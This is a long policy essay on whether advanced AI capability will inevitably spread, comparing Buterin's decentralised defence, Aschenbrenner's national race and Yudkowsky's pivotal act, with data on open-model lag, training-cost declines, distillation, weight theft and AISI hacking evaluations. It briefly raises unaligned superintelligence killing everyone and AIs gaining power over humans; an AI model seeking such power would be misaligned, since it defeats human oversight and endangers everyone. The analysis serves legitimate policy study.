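# If AI capability is bound to spread: the arguments for decentralised defence, a national race and forcible prevention

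## What the claim that AI will spread says and does not say

In writing about AI, proliferation means the spread of a capability from its first developer to other companies, states, groups or individuals. Many of the people who worry most about advanced AI think nobody can prevent this for long, because chips get cheaper, researchers publish their methods and competitors catch up. Three well-known writers have argued from roughly this premise for policies that are hard to combine.

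Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for decentralised defences against AI-enabled attacks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States and its allies to build the most powerful systems first and then set terms for everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin* that whoever first controls such a system has to use it to stop others from building a dangerous one.

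The three arguments reach different conclusions partly because "spread" does not mean the same thing in all three, and partly because each adds a further assumption. People who argue about whether AI will spread often leave that assumption unexamined.

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, so which systems it includes changes every few months. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also uses the term this way. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on one widely used index at the start of September 2026 were closed and the next four were open.

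Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a looser term for AI that matches humans across most of that work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A perfectly aligned model can still do terrible damage for a malicious user, so misuse and loss of control are separate problems. The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack.

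### Four different claims

Suppose one developer trains the first model that can guide a person with no expertise through an attack on a national power grid. "Proliferation is inevitable" could then mean at least four things, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

It could mean that a capability, once it exists, will become cheap and common. Call this the cost claim. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the mechanism in a small model. The performance p that a developer gets from a training budget of i dollars is

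p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware raises f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so the budget needed for any given p keeps falling. An image classifier with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Buterin has a rule of thumb for the same thing: what takes a supercomputer today will likely be possible on a laptop in five years.

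In the grid example, the capability could spread even if the developer had no serious rival and never lost its model's weights, and governments kept an agreement to halt work on anything more capable. Chips and training methods would still improve for ordinary commercial reasons, and some years later a small company could train a model that matched the old one without breaking the agreement. The novice would then have his tool, although nobody had built anything more capable than the original system.

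The rivals claim is that competitors will build the next system whatever any single developer does. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, applies this to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that the company at first shared only with selected organisations. It argues that such restraint works only if no one else builds the same thing. In the grid case, three competitors might be months behind and certain to catch up. But if training stays ruinously expensive, and all four companies guard their weights and block attack requests, the companies will have the capability and the novice won't. Governments could also still stop all four at once, and this joint restraint might work even if one firm's restraint is futile.

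The weights claim is that stolen or published weights will give others frontier capability. A trained model is a file, and anyone with a copy can run it without having paid for the training. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer who publishes the weights lets others skip the cost barrier, and cannot take the release back. Imagine that a foreign intelligence service steals a copy of the grid-attacking model and keeps it secret. The service now has a frontier model that it could not have trained, and it may be unable to train the successor. (Aschenbrenner fears that a stolen model might be good enough at AI research to do that job itself.) The novice still has no access to the model. If the service had posted the file online, he could have had it that afternoon. The claims are therefore separable, but an event that makes one true can easily make another true.

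The final claim, the halt claim, is that no stop to the development of more capable AI can last. Buterin argues that, in a world without totalitarian control, "whoever 'cheats' the most" and finds deniable ways to keep advancing will get ahead. He grants that slowing down can work for a while, and cites nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. But a halt can fail without AI capability spreading. For example, governments could agree to stop, and three years later the leading developer's own government could withdraw, allowing the developer to resume with the same lead as before.

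People tend to treat these claims as one. A single point in *AGI Ruin* contains three of them: five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can, ever weaker actors with ever less computing power will follow, and joint restraint by the powerful only delays this. Yudkowsky may be right about all three, but they need different evidence. Falling training costs support the second but are weak evidence about whether a treaty would survive. Mozilla puts open models about four months behind closed ones, which is good evidence that competitors follow quickly, but only under present conditions, when almost nobody is trying to stop them.

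### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two targets that a policy might have. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced systems are at the time. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

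Training the best model in the world takes more and more money and chips, so a government concerned with the frontier can watch a small number of enormous projects. But the cost of reproducing any particular level of ability falls quickly after somebody first reaches it, so a government that wants to keep terrorists from using AI to hack the power grid has to watch more people each year, using smaller machines. Toner gives the example of export controls on chips, which are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

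Toner explains the difficulty by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. If advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium and the level of enrichment needed for a small bomb, inspectors could at first track large stocks of uranium and big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become more invasive and less effective at the same time. Real nuclear technology has not developed like this, which is partly why controls on it have worked as well as they have. With AI, Toner writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

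The comparison works well for access to the model itself, but less well for the whole attack. In Toner's imagined world, uranium is the thing everyone needs, so once it is everywhere there is nothing left to control. A would-be bioterrorist with a capable model also needs DNA and laboratory supplies, which don't become untraceable because the model got cheaper. Toner lists screening access to such materials as a possible defence.

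The spread of AI capability also doesn't imply that the leaders lose their lead. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the improvements that let a small developer reach an existing level of performance (the access effect) also let a big developer reach a new level for the same money (the performance effect). Everyone improves, but the biggest spenders stay ahead and discover new capabilities first. AI can therefore spread to everyone while a few companies control the best systems. The exception is when performance has a ceiling. Handwritten-digit classifiers, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for any developer to stay ahead.

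The frontier could still be what matters for misuse if defenders with the best models can beat attackers with last year's. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Pilz and colleagues agree for cybersecurity, where a stronger model could find vulnerabilities before a weaker one does, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even against a defender with superior models. Whether a lead protects anyone depends on the offence–defence balance, which can't be determined from data on how fast models spread.

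### From a premise to a policy

Each argument starts from the premise that AI will spread, in one of the senses above. It adds an assumption about how well defence can work or what power a lead confers, and then reaches a conclusion about what to do.

Buterin relies mostly on the cost claim and adds that defences can become good enough without a central protector, who would also be dangerous. Aschenbrenner starts from the claims about rivals and theft, and adds that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Yudkowsky adds that a single unaligned superintelligence, built by anyone, would kill everybody, so defending against most of them is useless. Changing these added assumptions would change the conclusions, even with the same premise.

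*Project Glasswing* (2026) announces Anthropic's programme to give selected organisations access to its Mythos model. The company reports that the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and warns that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It therefore argues for giving defenders early access, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. The same announcement also gives the emergence of these capabilities as a reason why the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". The two recommendations are compatible, but they need separate support. Early access helps if defenders can patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The case for a national lead depends on what the leading country can do with that lead and how its rivals respond.

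On its own, the premise that AI will spread establishes only that nobody should rely permanently on denying access. If the cost claim is right, keeping novices away from grid-hacking models cannot be the whole plan for the next thirty years. The other versions of the premise are similarly reasons not to rely forever on one company's abstention, on secrecy or on a halt. No version of the premise is an argument against delay. Toner rejects indefinite non-proliferation as a goal but still favours delaying the wide availability of a dangerous capability, because the extra time is useful for preparing defences.

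*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, asks whether gating access to one provider controls a capability, or only controls who can use it easily and who must look elsewhere. That is a fair question, but gating would have some value even if it only did the latter, because an attacker who has to look elsewhere may lose months. Toner similarly criticises open-source advocates who show that controls would be draconian and ineffective and then stop. If the models can help people cause catastrophes, showing that one response fails does not remove that risk.

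### "Will spread" and "will spread unless someone stops it"

The claim is also ambiguous in a way that matters most for the people who want to use force. Someone who thought AI would spread no matter what anyone did could not sensibly recommend stopping it.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that restraint by powerful actors only delays the deadline "unless computer hardware and computer software progress are both brought to complete severe halts" worldwide. The equation above shows why both must stop. If chips stop improving but algorithms don't, f_a keeps rising and the budget needed for a given capability keeps falling, until it drops below whatever limit the authorities have set. He proposes a pivotal act, a use of powerful AI that changes the world enough to prevent others from later causing an AI catastrophe. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run these models,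 though he says he doesn't advocate that one.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the AI safety researcher Seth Herd predicts that AGI will proliferate unless somebody performs a pivotal act, even if researchers have solved alignment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is also conditional. It holds that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world first leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. His remedy would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Both predictions assume that a certain kind of power stays absent, and Herd and Bostrom offer them partly as reasons to consider creating it.

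Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the conditional version of the claim. According to Buterin's summary, he wants the US to win a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a limit on how many machines it runs. That plan makes sense only if a sufficiently dominant country could hold back the spread of AI.

Even Buterin's claim is conditional on the world not being totalitarian. He seems to accept that enough surveillance and coercion might stop the spread, but to think that living under them would be its own disaster. Toner likewise objects to indefinite controls both because she thinks they would fail and because she thinks they would damage freedom. Only the first reason implies that AI will spread regardless, since the second allows that people could perhaps prevent it by giving up freedom she thinks they should keep.

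These writers disagree less about whether anyone could stop AI from spreading than about how much force it would take, who would hold that force and for how long. Buterin himself would accept some force. If liability law proved insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, using industrial chips that stop running unless several international bodies keep approving them. He calls this a temporary stopgap because of the laptop five years later.

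## How fast AI capability spreads and what slows it

Buterin's rule of thumb allows five years for a capability to move from a supercomputer to a laptop. Researchers can compare that guess with how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as an earlier closed one, or with how quickly the cost of training such a model from scratch falls. A downloadable model takes months to appear, but the cost of training a very expensive model takes years to fall. The downloadable model comes sooner because whoever publishes it has already paid for the training.

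### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2.

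These scores are rough. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch estimated the lag at three months, and the increase to four is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

An average over many benchmarks is also a poor guide to any one dangerous skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports results from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience. The second is a set of simulated computer networks that the model has to break into unaided. Breaking into one of these networks requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly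 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models from January to September 2025.

AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from this result. A model that is five months behind at hacking could be two years behind at helping with a pathogen, or not behind at all. AISI also says its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats them as the weaker evidence because there were only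 a few. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

Later results don't show the gap continuing to shrink, though they come from tests that differ too much to form a single trend. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading US models. By October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, and Epoch's *Open-weight models* puts it 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch also found a lag of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test about assembling IKEA furniture.

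Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding known security flaws, ahead of the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on a benchmark for turning flaws into working attacks. Whether a Chinese model has "caught up" therefore depends on which skill is meant.

Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models in general. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. Adjusting for this would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. However, the same analysis notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse, and this would make the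 gap look larger than it is. Four to eight months seems a fair range for general ability, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the same range in December 2025.

All of these numbers measure past progress. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the frontier was where the laggard is now from how long the laggard will take to reach today's frontier. A hospital that wants to fix its systems before criminals can download something like Mythos needs the second number, which nobody can measure yet. The two numbers are equal only if the laggards take as long as the leaders did to get from the laggards' current level to today's frontier.

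The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their models. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho describes several companies changing their position on open models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of them in 2024, but Meta later seemed to back away from them. Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. If the few companies near the frontier all stopped publishing, the four-to-eight-month figure would no longer apply, and the spread of a capability would depend on how much it costs others to train a model that has it.

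### What it costs to train a comparable model

Better hardware is the steadier of the two trends that make training cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite data showing that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, which is growth of roughly 1.4× a year.

Algorithms improve faster, but nobody knows how much faster. An efficiency gain of 3× a year means that a developer needs a third as much compute (computing operations) next year to train a model of the same ability. Ho and colleagues arrived at 3× in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a later paper by Ho and others, has a main estimate of 6×. Aaron Scher got somewhere between 16× and 60× in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

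The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 3× estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The higher estimates include some of the gains from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Leaving out post-training makes a large difference, because early reasoning models needed about ten times less compute to reach a given score on some maths and science tests.

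Scher also studies a different question from the one other researchers often ask. He looks at how quickly others can repeat what a leader has done, which he calls catch-up, while they look at how much algorithmic improvements advance the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because a latecomer knows the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It is also more relevant to the cost claim.

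The statistics add further uncertainty. For each ability level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The slopes ranged from 2× a year to about 30,000×, with a median of 16× and a weighted average of 57×, which he rounds to 60×. One critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute inefficiently. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim.

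Trend lines fitted to a few models can still be badly wrong. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is an efficiency gain of more than 200 million times a year. Statistical estimates also vary with the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets 6× from its main method but about 10× from a check that observes individual models directly. Ho also accepts that one of his own estimates could be as much as nine times too fast, because it assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any one time. His best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Scher's is 20×, with a range of 2× to 200×.

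How much does this matter? Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model that cost $1 billion to train. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the time until the training costs $1 million is

t = log(1,000) / log(g)

| Efficiency gain per year | Years to $1 million, algorithms only | Years if hardware also improves 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 6× | 3.9 | 3.2 |
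| 16× | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 60× | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Algorithmic progress alone would take 10 years to lower the price that far at the low end of Ho's range (2×), and 1.8 years at the high end (50×). A government that plans for six years but has only two would have a serious problem. In every row of the table, though, the price eventually falls to one that a small company could pay.

The calculation leaves out several things that would slow the spread. It covers only the final training run, although Ho reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final runs. A latecomer also needs people who know how to train large models. The fastest rates partly reflect training on the outputs of stronger models, so they depend on someone having built a stronger model and letting others query it.

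The same rate may not apply at every scale, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In one experiment, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at a very small scale and 26 times less when the training run was thirty times larger. If many improvements work like this, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget gets less out of them than the headline rate suggests. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper extrapolates from small experiments to models 100,000 times larger.

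The calculation also ignores the cost of running the model. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Running costs at this level won't stop a criminal who wants one attack, but they matter more to someone who wants to run thousands of copies for months. They can also rise as training costs fall, because reasoning models get some of their ability from using more compute on each question.

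In August 2025, Epoch also reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year, much sooner than the five years in the laptop rule. That finding is about running a model that somebody else trained, probably at a cost far beyond the laptop owner's budget. Training one on the laptop would take much longer.

### Copying and theft

Methods used to spread mostly through publication. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that advances now spread mainly when employees change companies, when something leaks, or when two teams have the same idea. Secrecy doesn't delay rivals much if they can work backwards from the result. Ho points out that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure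 model, within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

A company can also use distillation, in which it sends a frontier model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

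Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5% of the questions on a hard multiple-choice science test, where guessing gets about 25%. A distilled copy with 32 billion parameters got 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion got 33.8%. The original developer can also keep its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so that would-be copiers have only its older ones. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation saves a company several times its compute across a broad set of abilities, and can save far more on a narrow set, which may be all a bad actor needs.

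Copying helps to explain why open models stay so close. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. If algorithmic efficiency improves 6× a year, making up for a tenfold shortage of compute would take about 15 months. At 60× a year, a rate that includes the benefits of copying, it would take under seven months, which fits the observed lag better. The comparison is rough because companies divide their compute differently between training, experiments and customers.

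The risk of weight theft is harder to quantify. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, but they don't estimate how likely a theft is. The lag and efficiency figures don't help, because a company could lose a one-year lead over a foreign intelligence service in a day if its weights were stolen. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and many of them to run it at scale.

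### Why few can compete at the frontier

While any given capability gets cheaper, the most advanced systems get more expensive. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If hardware gets 1.4 times better per dollar each year, spending has to grow about 3.5-fold a year to sustain that growth. Ho expects the leading companies soon to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of chips. No criminal gang will build a data centre like that, and very few governments could build one quickly.

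AI chips come from an unusually narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, and Google and Amazon design their own, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few governments can therefore restrict who gets advanced chips, and the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access.

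The controls seem to have some effect at the frontier. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and because China is behind in making its own chips. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening. But Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, and Ho is much less sure about the longer run. The controls have had limited effect below the frontier, since many of the open-weight models a few months behind it come from Chinese companies subject to them.

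A ban on training runs above a certain size would need a lower and lower limit as algorithms improved. At Ho's rate of 10× a year, a limit that was just low enough today would have to be a thousand times lower in three years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that such limits would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

That assumes algorithms would keep improving at 10× under the ban, which they might not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes in method whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team at the University of Chicago found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A ban on big runs might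 therefore slow the algorithmic progress that would undermine it. It probably wouldn't stop that progress, though. Ho attributes much of the recent improvement to better training data, which people can keep working on without enormous clusters.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a dangerous technology that spread much less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them, Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and many countries that could have built a weapon never did.

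Determined rivals had more success in acquiring nuclear weapons. The American monopoly lasted four years, and spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union end it. Pakistan's programme used stolen centrifuge designs, and the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

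The treaty is also a poor precedent for a halt. It limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons but let five keep theirs, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing into the 1980s. The end of explosive testing is a closer match, because the leading powers restrained themselves. The United States, Russia and China had all stopped by the end of 1996, although the test ban treaty never came into force. But seismometers on other continents can detect a nuclear test, and nothing comparable would reveal that a company had found a better way to train its models.

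### How each version of the claim holds up

The cost claim has the best support. All the estimates show costs falling, and even on the slow ones, a small company could afford a billion-dollar capability after about six years. But the estimates don't show that costs would keep falling as fast under a ban on large training runs. In the grid-attack example, the capability would probably still spread during such a ban, but it might take a decade or more.

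The claim about rivals is true for a small group of companies. Several can follow a leader within a year, so a company that holds back alone delays a new capability by only months. There is little evidence that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can overtake it, and even less evidence that the group will grow while the cost of entry keeps rising.

Model weights can spread through publication or theft. Companies already publish weights for models that are months behind the frontier, but their managers or governments could decide to stop this. Theft is plausible, and a single success could be enough for the weights to spread, but calling it inevitable is a judgement about the security of particular companies, which trends in the data cannot settle.

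The halt claim has the weakest support, mainly because governments haven't tried one. The narrow chip supply chain would make a halt easier to start than most people assume, but it would become harder to maintain each year as algorithms improved. The nuclear record suggests that an agreement could hold for decades if violations were easy to see. AI violations are easy to see when they involve a giant data centre, and violations on that scale would matter most in the first few years.

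## The case for decentralised defence

Buterin first set out his position in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Like Andreessen, he thinks technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit won't find the right direction by themselves. He called his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential (speeding up some technologies more than others). In *d/acc*, his follow-up from January 2025, he summarises this as building things that make defence easier relative to attack, without handing more power to central authorities.

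### Why neither restraint nor a protector

Buterin's argument starts from his view that restraint can't last, because cheats get ahead. A fair amount of history counts against this. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and lists asbestos, CFCs and DDT. Buterin himself credits an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, with the recovery of the ozone layer. But these cases are weaker evidence against him than they seem, because the temptation to cheat would be far greater with AI. A country that secretly kept developing it might get a much stronger army, whereas secretly using CFCs only made refrigerators slightly cheaper.

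If people can't hold dangerous technology back for ever, they will have to live with it, and Buterin thinks how they live will depend on whether attack or defence is easier. Where attack is easier, he expects constant danger until somebody offers protection and then stays in charge permanently. He points out that mountains helped to protect both Switzerland and the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, while the open Eurasian steppe produced conquerors. Switzerland gives its cantons and voters an unusual amount of power. These examples are suggestive at best, since mountains have not given Afghanistan a similarly free government, but his claim only requires that strong defences make free government easier to keep.

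Buterin has a better argument from his experience with Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which a crowd decides how to divide money between public projects. When some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom part of the crowd disliked, he suggested letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups are much worse at punishing than at rewarding, which is why even democratic organisations tend to leave punishment to a central board. Defensive technology reduces the need for punishment. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to go after people who spread a disease, and if software is secure, police have less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers.

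Buterin argues against relying on a central protector because central authorities are often the source of the danger. He says that research funded by several governments may have caused Covid, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. The second example is stronger, because the origin of Covid remains in dispute.

AI also makes a bad central government harder to escape. Old empires had to leave some places alone because their rulers could pay attention to only so much. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools could let an elite of 500 people run a whole country. Armies also sometimes refused rulers' orders, which robot soldiers wouldn't do.

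Other people seem to share Buterin's distrust of central power. In nine polls across three platforms, he asked whether people would rather let a single company, government or multinational body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or have everyone wait ten years. A majority chose delay in every poll. The polls were small, and people who answer Buterin's polls are probably more suspicious of central power than most. He also asked whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing a few developers. This is an odd suggestion, because he thinks bans don't last.

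He concludes that we should build technology that protects people without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His argument gives good reasons to want such technology, but doesn't show that it would work well enough.

### The four fields of defence

Buterin divides defence into the physical, the biological, the digital and the informational.

For physical defence, he cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working after an attack. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. A town that can produce its own food and power would lose fewer people to the same bomb. Satellite internet has similarly kept Ukraine connected during the war.

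For biology, he most favours cleaner indoor air. Filters remove airborne pathogens and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, kills them, so fewer spread between people. Neither method requires identifying the pathogen, so both can work from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone has a test or a vaccine. He compares this to the work of nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water.

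Sandboxing is one mechanism of cyber defence. An ordinary program may be able to read all of the user's files, while a web application runs inside the browser, which denies it that access. An attacker who takes over the application still has to break out of the browser to reach the files. Buterin thinks the gradual move from downloaded programs to browser applications has made computers a lot safer without most users noticing.

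Information defence is for cases in which reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is. People readily agree that a thief who empties a wallet is an attacker, but they agree less easily about someone who writes a misleading political post. Buterin likes Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections to posts. Its algorithm favours notes that users from different political sides approve of, so one side can't get a note shown just by having more users.

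Decentralised defence needs funding. Nielsen notes that safety is often a public good, which markets supply too little of, and that Buterin's 2023 essay didn't specify how to change the market. In *d/acc* Buterin proposes better ways of funding open projects. In the latest, deep funding, jurors make small comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. Anyone can submit AI models to fill in the comparisons the jurors didn't make, and the money is divided according to the combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers.

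This is a clever way to divide money, but it doesn't raise any. Putting air filters in every school and office in a country would cost far more than writing open-source software, and it seems unlikely to happen without governments.

### A pandemic in 2042

Buterin's most detailed picture of success is an imagined outbreak in 2042. By then, the world has already stopped two potential pandemics by spotting them early through wastewater tests and open analysis of social media. This time, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, imply a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases.

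Scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence yesterday. Owners of pocket air testers can now download an update that detects it from one breath or from 15 minutes of room air. Open instructions for making a vaccine with equipment that any modern hospital has should follow within weeks. For now, most people rely on the filters in their buildings. One person with an immune condition runs an AI assistant on his own device. It uses air data from thousands of participants to recommend the safest restaurants. Cryptography lets the participants share the data without revealing who they are.

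Two months later the disease is gone. About 60% of people wore a mask when their tester beeped and stayed at home when they tested positive, which, together with the filtered air, was enough to end it. Simulations suggest the disease could have been five times worse than Covid was twenty years earlier.

Would that work? Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Suppose R starts at R₀, clean air divides it by a, and a share c of the population follows the advice so well that they never pass the virus on. Then

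R = (R₀ / a) × (1 − c)

With c at 60%, the disease dies out only if R₀ / a is below 2.5. In a later essay, Buterin guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, which would stop any disease with an R₀ below 10. That includes the original strain of Covid, at around 3, but not measles, at 12 to 18. The true threshold would be lower than 10 because real masks leak and sick people live with their families.

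Still, wearing a mask when a device beeps is a modest thing to ask of people, and nobody in the story forces anyone to do it. But the story depends on cities having tested their wastewater and landlords having installed filters years before the virus existed. It also covers only one outbreak, with 17 years to prepare. An AI or a terrorist could release several pathogens at once, and might do so much sooner.

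### What goes wrong without each part

Buterin explains d/acc by asking what happens to people who accept two of its parts and drop the third.

Those who drop "defensive" want any technology to spread widely and quickly. They may avoid a dictatorship by the group they fear. But if the tools they spread help attackers more than defenders, everyone remains exposed to catastrophe or to a self-appointed protector, and nothing stops AIs from gaining power over humans in general.

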